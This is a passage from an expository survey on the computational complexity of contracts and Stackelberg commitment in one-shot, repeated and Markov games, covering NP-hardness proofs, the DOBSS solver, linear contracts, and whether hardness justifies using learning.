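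With three strategies, the company has to distinguish the one it wants from a weighted mixture of the other two. In such a mixture, sales of different products are generally no longer independent, so the company cannot consider each product separately. Finding the outcome that best distinguishes the wanted strategy from the mixture is then NP-hard, and so is finding the optimal contract.

The problem becomes easier if the agent is willing to follow a recommended strategy that gives him up to $\delta$ less expected utility than his best one. In this case, for any fixed number of strategies, an algorithm can find a contract at least as good for the company as the exact optimum in time polynomial in $m$ and $1/\delta$. The company can then remove the agent's temptation to deviate by multiplying all payments by $1 - \sqrt{\delta}$ and adding a share $\sqrt{\delta}$ of the rewards. If the expected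 reward is at most 1 and $\delta$ is 0.0001, this lowers the company's utility by 1 per cent plus at most 0.01.

If the number of strategies can also grow, it is NP-hard to guarantee any constant share of the optimum, even when the agent tolerates a very small loss. If the agent tolerates a larger fixed loss $\delta$, a linear contract achieves a constant share of the largest possible surplus, and that share depends on $\delta$.

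### Paying to inspect the work

A principal can also decide how much to find out about the agent's work. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that buys text or code from an AI provider, which may secretly use a cheaper model than the company wants. The company first sees a rough signal of quality for free, such as the length of an answer, and can then pay for a closer inspection. Its contract sets which signals lead to an inspection and what the provider earns in each case.

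For a fixed inspection plan, the best payments can be found with a linear program. But with $\ell$ signals there are $2^\ell$ plans, and Saig and colleagues prove that guaranteeing any constant share of the optimum is NP-hard. In their reduction, each signal is a vertex of a network and each edge is a way for the provider to cheat, which the company can detect only by inspecting one of the edge's ends. To deter all cheating, the company has to inspect a vertex cover. The uninspected vertices form an independent set, and the company's utility is roughly proportional to their number. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of models is fixed. It can also be solved in polynomial time if the company wants the most expensive model, the inspection result is independent of the first signal, and better results are more indicative of more expensive models.

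When the company can inspect at random, no optimal contract exists, because it can always reduce its inspection costs by inspecting half as often and doubling the payments that follow an inspection. As it repeats this, its inspection costs approach zero while the promised payments grow without limit. Saig and colleagues show that an optimal contract exists if an inspection can only lower the provider's pay, or if the company cannot commit to inspection probabilities. In the second case, the problem is again NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor.

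The experiments used instances small enough to solve by enumeration. In one, a company bought answers to general questions from a provider that could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. Under the best contract, the company inspected only answers of up to 250 characters, and paid $0.47 if human judges preferred the answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo. It paid $0.03 for any longer answer without inspection. This gave the provider a reason to use GPT-4o, and the company earned $1.00 per answer on average, 14 per cent more than under the best contract that did not adapt inspections to the first signal.

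## What changes when principal and agent interact over many steps?

When an agent acts more than once, the principal can make the terms he faces later depend on what he does now. This gives her influence over him even if she pays him nothing. But she has to decide in advance how to respond to everything that might happen.

Suppose a brewer can order hops from a supplier once a month for a year. If she orders and he delivers good hops, she gains 2 and he gains 1. If he delivers poor hops, she loses 1 and he gains 2. If she orders nothing, both get 0. If she could order only once, he would deliver poor hops, so she would not order.

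Over a year, she can commit to stop ordering permanently as soon as he delivers poor hops. This threat doesn't work in month 12, because he has no later orders to lose. If she planned to order nothing that month, he would cheat in month 11, and by the same reasoning in every earlier month. She therefore promises that, if all his deliveries have been good, she will toss a coin in month 12 and order if it lands heads. The promise is worth 1 to him, exactly what he would gain by cheating in month 11. He delivers good hops for eleven months, and she earns 11 × 2 − 1/2 = 21.5 on average.

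Her commitment also has to cover situations that never arise. Each month can end with good hops, poor hops or no order, so there are $3^{11}$ = 177,147 possible histories before the last month. One simple rule covers all of them here, but in other games the best response may differ from one history to the next.

### Four models

Researchers use several models of interaction over time:

- A game tree lists every possible course of play. Each branching point belongs to a player or to chance, and each ending gives the players their utilities.
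- In a repeated game, the players play the same one-round game again and again and can react to what happened earlier. The brewer and her supplier are an example.
- A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, is an MDP with more than one decision-maker. The players' actions together determine their rewards and the probabilities of the next state.
- In a principal-agent MDP, the principal offers a contract in every state. The agent's hidden action leads by chance to an outcome, which determines her reward, his payment and the next state.

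"Polynomial time" means different things in these models because it is measured relative to the size of the input. A game tree contains every history, so an algorithm that looks at each history once is fast by this measure. A Markov game describes the same histories much more compactly. With ten states and twenty steps, there can be $10^{20}$ sequences of states, too many for an algorithm to examine one by one.

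### Choosing which threats to make

In 2010, Letchford and Conitzer worked out which game trees make the leader's best commitment easy to compute. With two players, no chance moves and no hidden moves, computing it takes polynomial time. The algorithm works backwards from the endings and records which outcomes the leader can bring about from each position. Where she moves, she can bring about any outcome that is achievable after one of her options. Where the follower moves, she can threaten to make the other branches as bad for him as possible, so she can get him to take a branch if it gives him at least as much as they would. At the start of the tree, she picks her best outcome and adds the threats it needs. For mixed strategies, the algorithm records combinations of utilities instead of single endings, but it is still fast.

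Chance moves make the problem NP-hard, whether or not the leader can use mixed strategies. The proof is a reduction from KNAPSACK, the problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. In an instance with three jobs, the follower can walk away for a payoff of −4, or stay and let chance pick one of the jobs with equal probability. He then does the job or refuses it. If he refuses, the leader either lets him off or imposes a punishment exactly as bad for him as the job.

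If the principal has committed to punishing the agent for refusing a job, he does the job, because he breaks ties in her favour. Otherwise, he refuses without penalty. The table shows the average value of each threat, given that each job comes up only a third of the time.

| Job | Leader's average gain from the threat | Follower's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |

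The follower stays only if the threats lower his average payoff by at most 4. Any two of them lower it by at least 5, so the leader does best by threatening only job 1, which gives her 6. With thirty jobs, she would have about a billion sets of threats to choose from, and finding the best one is the same as solving the knapsack problem.

The leader gains nothing by randomizing whether she punishes refusal. If she punished it only two thirds of the time, the follower would refuse, because the punishment would then be less bad for him on average than doing the job.

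However, the knapsack problem is easy to approximate, and so are these games. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) gives algorithms for trees with chance moves that get within any chosen error of the optimum, in time polynomial in the size of the tree and the inverse of that error. The paper also proves that the problem is NP-hard without chance moves if the players sometimes move simultaneously, and leaves open whether a fast approximation exists for that case.

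### What signals add

The leader can do better in the job game if she can signal to the follower. She decides at random in advance whether to punish refusal, and tells him the result when a job comes up. He does the job if he hears that she will punish refusal, and otherwise refuses. She can now threaten punishment every time for job 3 and two thirds of the time for job 2, with an average loss to him of 2 + 2 = 4. Her average gain rises from 6 to 4 + 10/3, or about 7.33.

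Signals also make the computation easier. Let $q_i$ be the probability that she threatens job $i$, $g_i$ her gain and $w_i$ his cost. She maximises

$$\sum_i q_i g_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i q_i w_i \le 4, \quad 0 \le q_i \le 1,$$

which is a linear program. Without signals, each $q_i$ would have to be 0 or 1. Bošanský and colleagues prove that, with signals, the leader's best commitment takes polynomial time to compute in any two-player game tree where all past moves are visible, even with chance moves and simultaneous moves. This result assumes that she can signal whenever the follower is about to move, and that she can commit to punish him if he ignores a recommendation.

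The timing of a signal can be crucial. In one of Letchford's examples, the follower can end the game at once with a payoff of 2, which leaves the leader with 0. If he continues, he can then either take 1, which gives the leader 2, or let her decide whether he gets 3 or 0. She gets 0 whichever she picks.

Without signals, the principal always gets 0. If the agent expects less than 2 from her decision, he ends the game at once, and if he expects more, he continues and lets her decide. With signals, she can toss a coin in advance to determine whether her decision gives him 3 or 0, and tell him the result between his two choices. He then lets her decide if he is due to get 3, and takes 1 if he is due to get 0. He gets 2 on average, so he is willing to continue, and she gets 1 on average. If she told him the result before his first choice, he would end the game whenever he was due to get 0. If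 she told him only after his second, he would always let her decide rather than take 1, since he would expect 1.5.

### What the leader can remember

In a Markov game that goes on forever, where later rewards count for less, the simplest commitment is a stationary strategy, which depends only on the current state. Letchford et al. (2012) showed that finding the best stationary strategy is NP-hard, with or without signals.

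The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT. Chance picks a clause, and from there the players can move to the state of one of its variables, where the leader chooses "true" or "false". In the state for $x_1$, a clause that contains $x_1$ needs "true", and a clause that contains "not $x_1$" needs "false". Since the leader makes the same choice whichever clause she came from, she can satisfy every clause only if a single assignment satisfies them all.

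If she remembered the clause, she could set a variable to "true" after one clause and "false" after another, and the proof would fail. But if she remembers only a fixed number of rounds, the proof still works, because adding enough idle rounds between clauses and variables makes her forget the clause. If she remembers everything but cannot send signals, the problem is still NP-hard, because a Markov game can contain the job game. If she has both full memory and signals, an algorithm can get within any $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in polynomial time.

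*Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies a more general game with a fixed number of steps. Each player privately observes something about the state. In every step, the agent reports what he has seen, the principal recommends an action, and then both act. Finding the principal's best policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which includes every problem in NP.

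The problem becomes tractable if, at the end of each step, both players learn the state and everything that happened. Gan and colleagues then compute a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. Being honest and obedient is exactly optimal for the agent if the rewards and probabilities are known, and approximately optimal if the principal first has to learn the probabilities. If only the principal sees everything, an agent who remains uncertain about the state could still face a PSPACE-hard problem.

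Their algorithm keeps track of promises instead of listing the histories. For each state and step, it computes all the pairs of utilities that the principal and agent could get from there on. In the hops example, if the brewer orders in month 12 with probability $q$, the pair is $(-q, 2q)$. To get good hops in month 11, she needs a pair that gives the supplier at least 1, and the best of these for her is $(-1/2, 1)$. She can work back through the year without considering each of the 177,147 histories, because the only thing that matters about the past is how much utility she has promised him. Finitely repeated games are a special case of the model, so the algorithm applies to them too.

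Policies that depend on history can therefore be easier to optimise than stationary ones, although there are far more of them. Gan and colleagues cite earlier work on a related game with no final step, in which the principal knows more than the agent and chooses what to tell him. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can even approximate the principal's best stationary strategy in that game, unless the agent cares only about the present.

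### When one player is more patient

The principal can also gain from promises if the two players value the future differently. *Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) considers Markov games in which whatever one player gains, the other loses, but the leader is more patient. In the paper's first example, delaying a reward by one step multiplies its value by 0.9 for the leader and by 0.1 for the follower.

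The follower starts in a safe state where nobody pays anything. If he leaves it, the leader can take 1 from him in every later step. She values these gains at 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, but he values his losses at only 0.1 + 0.01 + … = 1/9, because he hardly cares about the future. He therefore agrees to leave if she pays him 1/9 at the start, and she keeps about 8.89. If she could not pay him, she would have to give him something back in later steps and could get only about 6.6. If he committed first, he would stay in the safe state and she would get 0.

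Bahmani and colleagues prove that finding the best stationary strategy in such games is NP-hard even with payments. Without payments, the problem remains NP-hard if strategies can also depend on the number of steps played. With both payments and memory, it is no harder than solving a discounted game in which the players have opposite interests and are equally patient. That problem is in both NP and co-NP, the class of problems for which a proof of "no" is quick to check, so it is very unlikely to be NP-hard.

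Two assumptions make this possible. The follower must accept or reject the whole plan at the start, so the leader doesn't have to plan for him leaving halfway through. The players must also differ clearly in patience, which their discount factors measure. After a certain number of steps, the follower's remaining gains and losses are so small to him that the leader can follow the plan that is best for her. That number grows as the discount factors get closer. With factors of 0.55 and 0.50, the algorithm did not finish within its ten-minute limit on a game with an 8 × 8 grid.

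### Bonuses under a budget

In the simplest principal-agent MDPs, the principal sees what the agent does and adds bonuses to the rewards he already gets. Computer scientists call this reward shaping. For example, a navigation company could pay drivers to explore new routes. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) reviews the earlier work. If the principal already knows which policy she wants the agent to follow, she can find the bonuses with a linear program. Haoqi Zhang and David Parkes showed in 2008 that choosing the policy as well is NP-hard.

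A limited budget alone makes the principal's choice hard to compute. Suppose an agent will do each of three jobs only for a bonus of 4, 3 and 2 respectively, the jobs are worth 6, 5 and 4 to the principal, and she can spend 4. Choosing which jobs to pay for is again a knapsack problem. In 2024, Omer Ben-Porat and colleagues found polynomial-time approximation algorithms for two kinds of MDP. In one, the states form a tree, so there is only one way to reach each state. In the other, the result of each action is certain and the number of steps is fixed. Both restrictions limit how a bonus in one state can affect the agent's choices in others.

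If the principal has no budget limit and subtracts the bonuses from her utility, the problem is easy to solve. She solves one ordinary MDP to find the policy that maximises the sum of both players' rewards, then pays the agent just enough in each state to make him as well off as he would be without her. She cannot make him worse off than that, because her payments cannot be negative, so no other commitment is better for her.

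The principal may also act in the environment herself, as a company does when its own software works alongside a supplier's. *Stackelberg Learning with Outcome-based Payment* (2025) models this as a Markov game in which the leader commits both to a policy and to payments for certain outcomes. Planning is computationally intractable when the players' rewards can differ arbitrarily. In the one-round game, by contrast, a leader who both acts and pays needs to solve only one linear program for each of the follower's actions. Even when the players' rewards are aligned, learning a good policy without payments can require too much data, but payments make learning efficient.

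### Commitments the principal would keep anyway

When month 12 comes, the brewer would rather not order. If a principal cannot bind herself to keep such promises, a subgame-perfect equilibrium is a more suitable prediction. In this kind of equilibrium, every player's plan is optimal from every point of the game onward. Backward induction can find one by solving the last step first and then working back to the start.

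The principal can lose a lot when promises aren't binding. Without a binding promise for month 12, the brewer's arrangement fails in that month, then in each earlier month back to the first, and she earns 0 instead of 21.5.

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the difference with a contract problem that has two steps and three states. The agent starts in one state and moves to a second after a success or a third after a failure. In each step he can work, which costs him 0.8 and succeeds with probability 0.9, or shirk, which costs nothing and succeeds with probability 0.1. A success is worth 14/9 (about 1.56) to the principal, who sees only whether the agent succeeds.

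In the last step, the principal has to pay the agent 1 for a success to make him work. He then gets 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 from working and 0.1 from shirking, and breaks the tie in her favour. She earns 0.9 × (14/9 − 1) = 0.5. If she paid nothing, he would shirk and she would earn about 0.16. She therefore pays 1 whether the first step succeeded or failed. Since he expects the same payoff in the last step either way, she also has to pay 1 for a success in the first step to make him work. Over the two steps, she earns 1 and he earns 0.2.

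If the principal can commit fully, she can threaten to offer the agent nothing in the second step if he fails in the first. Succeeding in the first step then also earns him the 0.1 he expects from the second, so she can lower the first payment to 0.9.

| | Subgame-perfect equilibrium | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for success in step 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Payment for success in step 2, after a success | 1 | 1 |
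| Payment for success in step 2, after a failure | 1 | 0 |
| Principal's expected utility | 1 | 1.056 |
| Agent's expected utility | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The threat saves the principal 0.1 whenever the first step succeeds, or 0.09 on average. It loses her about 0.34 whenever the first step fails, or 0.034 on average. Ivanov and colleagues calculate her utility as 1.04 because they value the state after a failure at 0, even though an agent who shirks there still succeeds one time in ten.

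Even when the agent works as she wants, bad luck means she has to carry out this threat one time in ten. Both would then gain from a new contract that paid 1 for a success, but if he expected her to agree to one, the threat would no longer work. Ivanov and colleagues consider subgame-perfect equilibrium more realistic for this reason. They also point out that an agent's mistake can trigger a punishment that hurts both players, which is a particular concern while he is still learning. Their learning algorithm therefore aims for a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A firm may be able to make the threat credible with a written contract that covers several years, but probably not if it negotiates every month.

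Hidden action causes the gap between the two solutions in this example. If the principal could see whether the agent worked, she would pay him exactly 0.8 for working and earn 0.6 in each step, or 1.2 in total. He would never earn more than his costs, so he would have no future profit that she could threaten to take away.

*Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for contracts in an MDP with a far-sighted agent. The algorithm starts at the last step and treats each state as a one-round contract problem, solving one linear program for each action. It then works backwards one step at a time, doing the same but adding the utility each player expects from later steps. With 20 steps, 100 states and 10 actions, this takes 20,000 linear programs, while trying every complete policy would be infeasible.

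The algorithm is fast because it chooses each later contract without regard to its effect on earlier behaviour. It therefore finds the subgame-perfect solution, which Wu and colleagues present as the best policy a principal can commit to at the start. In the two-step example, however, this solution gives her 1, while a better commitment gives her 1.056. To find that commitment, the algorithm would also have to consider contracts that are worse for her once a failure has occurred, as Gan and colleagues' method of tracking promises does in the games it covers.

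The table lists the main results. "Close approximation" means an algorithm can get within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in time polynomial in the size of the problem and $1/\varepsilon$.

| Model | Commitment allowed | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player game tree, no chance or hidden moves | Pure or mixed | Polynomial time | Letchford |
| The same with chance moves | Pure or mixed | NP-hard; close approximation | Letchford; Bošanský and colleagues |
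| The same with simultaneous moves but no chance | Mixed | NP-hard | Bošanský and colleagues |
| The same with chance and simultaneous moves | Mixed, with signals | Polynomial time | Bošanský and colleagues |
| Discounted Markov game | Stationary or limited memory, with or without signals | NP-hard | Letchford |
| Discounted Markov game | Full memory, no signals | NP-hard | Letchford |
| Discounted Markov game | Full memory, with signals | Close approximation | Letchford |
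| Markov game with private observations and a fixed number of steps | Full memory, with reports and recommendations | PSPACE-hard; close approximation if both players learn the history after each step | Gan and colleagues |
| Markov game with opposed rewards and unequal patience | Stationary, with or without payments | NP-hard | Bahmani and colleagues |
| The same, with clearly different discount factors | Memory and payments, accepted or rejected at the start | No harder than ordinary discounted games | Bahmani and colleagues |
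| MDP with bonuses for visible actions | Bonuses within a budget | NP-hard; approximation for two special kinds of MDP | Zhang and Parkes, and Ben-Porat and colleagues, reviewed by Ivanov and colleagues |
| Markov game with unrestricted rewards | Policy and outcome-based payments | Intractable | *Stackelberg Learning with Outcome-based Payment* |
| MDP with hidden actions and a fixed number of steps | Contracts that are optimal from every later state | Polynomial time | Wu and colleagues |

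## Is NP-hardness a good reason to use learning?

Some proposals to use learning start from the hardness results. In *Position*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose Social Environment Design, a framework in which software designs taxes and other economic rules and a simulated population responds to them. They note that linear programs solve games with one leader and one follower in polynomial time, but that games with several followers are NP-hard unless the followers are independent. They then present multi-agent reinforcement learning as a promising way to handle broader and more lifelike versions of these games, leaving the connection to NP-hardness implicit. They report no experiments and list finding learning algorithms that demonstrably converge as an open problem.

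In *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) explicitly give NP-hardness as a reason to use learning. They study several leaders who each try to influence one follower through the information they give him. For example, two ride-hailing companies know where demand is high and decide what to tell a driver who works for both. Finding one company's best policy, given the other's, is NP-hard even if a small error is acceptable. Hossain and colleagues therefore train a neural network to approximate the companies' utilities and use it to look for local equilibria, in which neither company gains by changing its policy slightly.

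A local equilibrium is easier to find than an optimal strategy, which is what the NP-hardness result is about. In the three-action contract example, a principal who changes her payment in small steps can get stuck at a utility of 3 when 3.5 is possible. A method that stops there may still be useful, but it has not solved the NP-hard problem.

A proof of NP-hardness does not show that exact methods are too slow for the games people want to solve, that simple approximations are not good enough, or that learning does better than both. Hardness favours learning only if all three are true.

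### Solving the hard problem exactly

Two years after Conitzer and Sandholm proved that hidden types make the leader's problem NP-hard, *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) presented an exact algorithm for it called DOBSS. DOBSS solves the whole problem as one mixed-integer linear program, an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers.

As before, $x_s$ is the probability that the leader plays $s$, and $v_\theta(s,a)$ is the utility of a follower of type $\theta$ who plays $a$. DOBSS adds a switch $y_{\theta a}$ for every type and action, which is 1 if that type takes that action and 0 if he does not. It also adds a variable $w_\theta$ for the utility of the type's best response. The main constraint is

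$$0 \;\le\; w_\theta - \sum_s x_s v_\theta(s,a) \;\le\; (1 - y_{\theta a})\,M,$$

where $M$ is a very large number. The left inequality makes $w_\theta$ at least as high as the type's utility from any action. If the switch for an action is on, the right side is zero, so this action must give him exactly $w_\theta$ and is therefore a best response. If the switch is off, the right side is so large that it has no effect.

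The leader's utility contains products of probabilities and switches, and DOBSS replaces each product with a single variable. The LP for lotteries makes the same substitution, but it lets the leader recommend different actions to the same type with different probabilities, while DOBSS requires each switch to be fully on or off.

A solver handles the switches with a method called branch and bound. It fixes a few of them, lets the others take fractional values, and solves the resulting LP. Allowing fractions only gives the leader more options, so the LP's optimal value is an upper limit on the utility she can get with those switches fixed. If that limit is no higher than the utility of a strategy the solver has already found, the solver can discard every pattern of responses that includes those fixed values.

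In the path $a$–$b$–$c$ from the independent-set reduction, for example, five follower types each cooperate or defect, which makes 32 patterns. Suppose the solver has already found the even mixture of $a$ and $c$, which gives the leader 8/9. If the type for edge $ab$ defects, she loses 1/3 and can get at most 2/3, so one check eliminates 16 patterns. A second check eliminates 8 more, those in which the type for edge $bc$ defects. Each vertex type that defects lowers her payoff by 1/9, so she can beat 8/9 only if all three cooperate. That would take a total probability of 3/2, which is impossible, so 8/9 is the optimum.

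Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on a game in which a security robot patrols two houses at a time and a robber, who knows how often the robot takes each route, picks a house to rob. The types of robber differ in what they want to steal and how much they fear capture. The table compares DOBSS with the method that solves one LP for each pattern of responses. Both ran on an ordinary desktop computer of the time, with a 30-minute limit.

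| Houses | Patterns with 14 types | One LP for each pattern | DOBSS with 14 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16,384 | about 1,000 seconds | under 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 4.8 million | finished with up to 7 types | under 10 seconds |
| 4 | 268 million | finished with up to 5 types | under 400 seconds |

The running time of DOBSS still grew exponentially. With seven houses, DOBSS solved almost no games with more than eight types within the time limit. If each additional type triples the running time, even a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about six more types.

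In these tests, an approximate method was slower than DOBSS, which is exact. Paruchuri and colleagues also ran ASAP, an earlier heuristic that considers only strategies with limited randomisation. On games with five to seven houses, ASAP took 62 per cent longer than DOBSS on average. With four houses, the leader's payoff under ASAP was 13 per cent below the optimum, counting failures as zero. In up to a fifth of the games with seven houses, ASAP wrongly reported that no solution existed.

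DOBSS was also the core of ARMOR, a security scheduling system that Los Angeles International Airport was testing in 2008. So an NP-hard problem can be small enough in practice that an exact solver is the obvious choice.

Later solvers refine the same idea. *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (2022) lists two methods that add constraints, called cuts, which exclude fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. Cuts lower the upper limits, so the solver can discard more patterns. Branch and cut adds them throughout the search, while cut and branch adds them only at the start.

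For security games with many steps, trial and error can be a better choice than exact methods. *A Generic Metaheuristic Approach to Sequential Security Games* (2019) describes two exact methods and a heuristic called O2UCT, which samples possible courses of play and concentrates on the promising ones. O2UCT found optimal or nearly optimal strategies in a range of test games, and its running time grew more slowly than that of the exact methods. Because the methods were run on the same games, these results are evidence for using a sampling method.

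An exact solver is also useful when it runs out of time, because it can still return the best strategy found so far and an upper bound on the optimal value. If the strategy is worth 0.80 to the leader and the bound is 0.84, she knows that she has at least 95 per cent of the optimum. Learning usually provides no such bound, so a leader whose learned strategy is worth 0.80 can't tell whether the optimum is 0.81 or 1.

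### Accepting a simple contract

A principal who needs an answer quickly can also restrict herself to linear contracts, which give the agent a fixed share $\alpha$ of every reward. If the agent takes action $i$, he expects $\alpha R_i - c_i$ and she expects $(1-\alpha)R_i$.

To find her best share, the principal can plot the agent's utility from each action as a line, with the agent's share $\alpha$ on the horizontal axis. The line for action $i$ starts at $-c_i$ and has slope $R_i$. At each share the agent picks the action with the highest line, so his utility follows the top edge of the lines, called the upper envelope. As his share rises, he moves to actions with steeper lines, and so higher expected rewards, and never returns to one he has left.

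In the three-action example, the lines are $0$, $4\alpha - 1$ and $6\alpha - 2$. The second overtakes the first at $\alpha = 1/4$, and the third overtakes the second at $\alpha = 1/2$.

| Agent's share | Agent's action | Agent's utility | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0 | **3** |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | **3** |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Between two shares at which the agent switches actions, raising the share only costs the principal money, so she only needs to check the lowest share that leads to each action. With $n$ actions there are at most $n$ such shares. In this example two of them give her 3, while the best contract of any kind gives her 3.5. A share of 1/2 pays the agent 0.5 for outcome 2, which makes action 2 more attractive. She therefore has to pay 3.5 instead of 3 for outcome 3 to make him prefer action 3.

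Dütting and colleagues give the worst-case loss from using a linear contract. With $n$ actions, the best contract of any kind can earn the principal up to $n$ times as much as the best linear one. This ratio is also at most of order $\log H$ if the highest expected reward is $H$ times the lowest, and at most of order $\log C$ if the highest cost is $C$ times the lowest. The loss can therefore be large only if there are many actions and both rewards and costs vary enormously.

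The bound of $n$ follows from the upper envelope. Number the actions in the order in which they appear on it, and let $\alpha_i$ be the share at which the agent switches from action $i-1$ to action $i$. He is indifferent at that point, so $\alpha_i R_i - c_i = \alpha_i R_{i-1} - c_{i-1}$. The surplus $W_i = R_i - c_i$ therefore rises by

$$W_i - W_{i-1} = (1-\alpha_i)(R_i - R_{i-1}) \;\le\; (1-\alpha_i) R_i.$$

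The right side is what the principal earns at the share $\alpha_i$. At a share of zero she earns the whole surplus of the first action, because it costs the agent nothing. Adding up these steps shows that the largest surplus is at most the sum of her earnings at the $n$ shares she checks. So the best of those shares earns her at least $1/n$ of the largest surplus, and no contract can earn her more than that surplus.

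Instances that come close to this limit look odd. Suppose three actions bring certain rewards of 1, 10 and 100 and cost the agent 0, 8.1 and 97.2. Under a linear contract, he switches to the second action when his share of the reward reaches 0.9 and to the third when it reaches 0.99, so the principal earns at most 1 from any action. A contract that pays him 97.2 for the reward of 100 and nothing otherwise earns her 2.8. If the pattern continues to ten actions, the best linear contract earns her 11 per cent of the optimum, but the largest reward is then a billion times the smallest.

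### What a linear contract protects against

Linear contracts also have an advantage over the optimal contract when the principal knows some of the agent's possible actions but suspects that he has others. She can judge each contract by the least it could earn her, whatever the unknown actions are. In 2015, the economist Gabriel Carroll proved that a linear contract is best by this standard.

In the three-action example, the optimal contract pays 3 for outcome 3 and gives the agent a utility of 1/2. Suppose the agent also has a free action, unknown to the principal, that leads to outcome 3 with probability slightly above 1/6 and otherwise to outcome 1. The agent prefers this action because its expected payment is slightly more than 1/2, and the principal then earns about 0.67 on average instead of 3.5.

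If she instead gives him a share $\alpha$ of the reward, he will switch only to an action that also benefits her. Suppose his best known action gives him a utility of $u$. Any action he likes better must have an expected reward of at least $u/\alpha$, so she earns at least $(1-\alpha)u/\alpha$. Her guarantee is highest at a share of about 0.58, where she earns at least 1.07 whatever other actions he has. If he has no others, she earns about 2.54.

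A similar result holds if the principal knows the cost and expected reward of every action but not the probabilities of the outcomes. Under a linear contract, the agent's expected payment for action $i$ is $\alpha R_i$, so she can predict his choice exactly without knowing those probabilities. Dütting and colleagues report that no contract has a better worst case than the best linear contract here either.

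Polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum for many kinds of team but, unless P = NP, not for a Stackelberg leader who faces many follower types. Learning might seem most attractive where no such guarantee is available.

### A learner is also an algorithm

Hardness results also apply to learning algorithms. A program that adjusts a neural network over a million simulated rounds is still an algorithm, so if it runs in polynomial time, the theorems limit what it can achieve.

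On a network with $|V|$ vertices and $|E|$ edges, the leader's expected utility in Conitzer and Sandholm's independent-set game is always a whole multiple of the probability of one vertex type,

$$\frac{1}{(|E|+1)\,|V|},$$

because each edge type is exactly $|V|$ times as likely. A strategy that comes within less than one such step of the optimum is therefore exactly optimal.

If a learner came this close on every network in polynomial time, we could use it to decide whether a given network has an independent set of size $K$. We would give it the network's game, work out how each type responds to the strategy it returns, and compare the leader's utility with the threshold in the reduction. On the path, one step is 1/9 and the threshold is 8/9, so any strategy worth more than 7/9 would settle the question. If P ≠ NP, every learner must therefore miss the optimum on some networks or take more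 than polynomial time.

Most learners use random numbers, but this barely changes the conclusion. If a polynomial-time learner succeeded on every network with probability 2/3, every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm, which computer scientists consider about as unlikely as P = NP.

The theorem for this game rules out only very accurate learners. With 100 vertices and 300 edges, one step is about 1/30,000, so a learner could come within 0.01 per cent of the optimum without contradicting the theorem. The result for Letchford and colleagues' version, which has no edge types, also rules out much cruder approximations.

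A learner that interacts with real people can observe their responses instead of computing them. In the independent-set game this saves almost no computation, because a computer can find a type's best response by comparing two numbers. It could save more when the agent's best response is hard to compute, as when he chooses among many overlapping tasks, though a real agent may not find his best response either.

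The argument depends on P ≠ NP, which nobody had publicly proved or disproved by 28 November 2026. Most computer scientists believe it, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), published that day. Five days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had published proofs concerning a closely related problem, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt near. If P equaled NP, fast algorithms for all these games would exist in principle, but Basu and Sabin point out that a proof of P = NP might not provide one that is fast enough to use.

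NP-hardness alone is no reason to prefer learning, because every practical method has to sacrifice speed or optimality on the hardest instances. An exact solver may take too long. A linear contract may earn less than the optimal contract, but by at most a known factor. A learned contract may also earn less, and the size of the shortfall is unknown unless another method provides a bound.

### Better reasons to use learning

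Learning has a clearer purpose when the principal lacks information. Computing a contract with an LP requires the agent's costs and probabilities, and computing a mixed strategy requires the follower's payoffs. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* points out that most theory assumes the leader knows these payoffs, but in applications she often doesn't and can only infer them from repeated interaction. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* adds that wrong estimates can harm the leader. In the three-action example, an error of half a per cent in one cost reduced the principal's utility to 28 per cent below the best possible.

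A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs has a reason to use learning that is unrelated to NP-hardness. It applies just as much to a game with one follower and two actions, which a computer could solve instantly if it had the payoffs. Learning the payoffs also doesn't remove the hardness. A leader who has learned the payoffs of fifty follower types still has to find one strategy to use against all of them, and may want a solver like DOBSS to do that.

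The principal may also have a simulator instead of a list of payoffs. Zhang and colleagues illustrate Social Environment Design with a game in which players pick apples in a shared field. If they pick every apple in an area, none grow back there. Each player sees only the nearby part of the field, and some care more than others about their neighbours' harvests. The principal taxes income at a separate rate in each of three brackets and divides the proceeds equally. The players vote on how she should weigh the total harvest against the poorest player's harvest.

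Nobody could list every plan that a player might follow in this game, let alone its payoff against every combination of the other players' plans, but a computer can easily run the game and count the apples. The principal has few options, since rates in steps of 10 per cent allow only 1,331 tax schedules. Predicting how the players will behave under each schedule is harder. Simulated learners can supply a prediction, but this takes a lot of computation because the players must learn again under every new schedule, so Zhang and colleagues want a principal that needs few trials.

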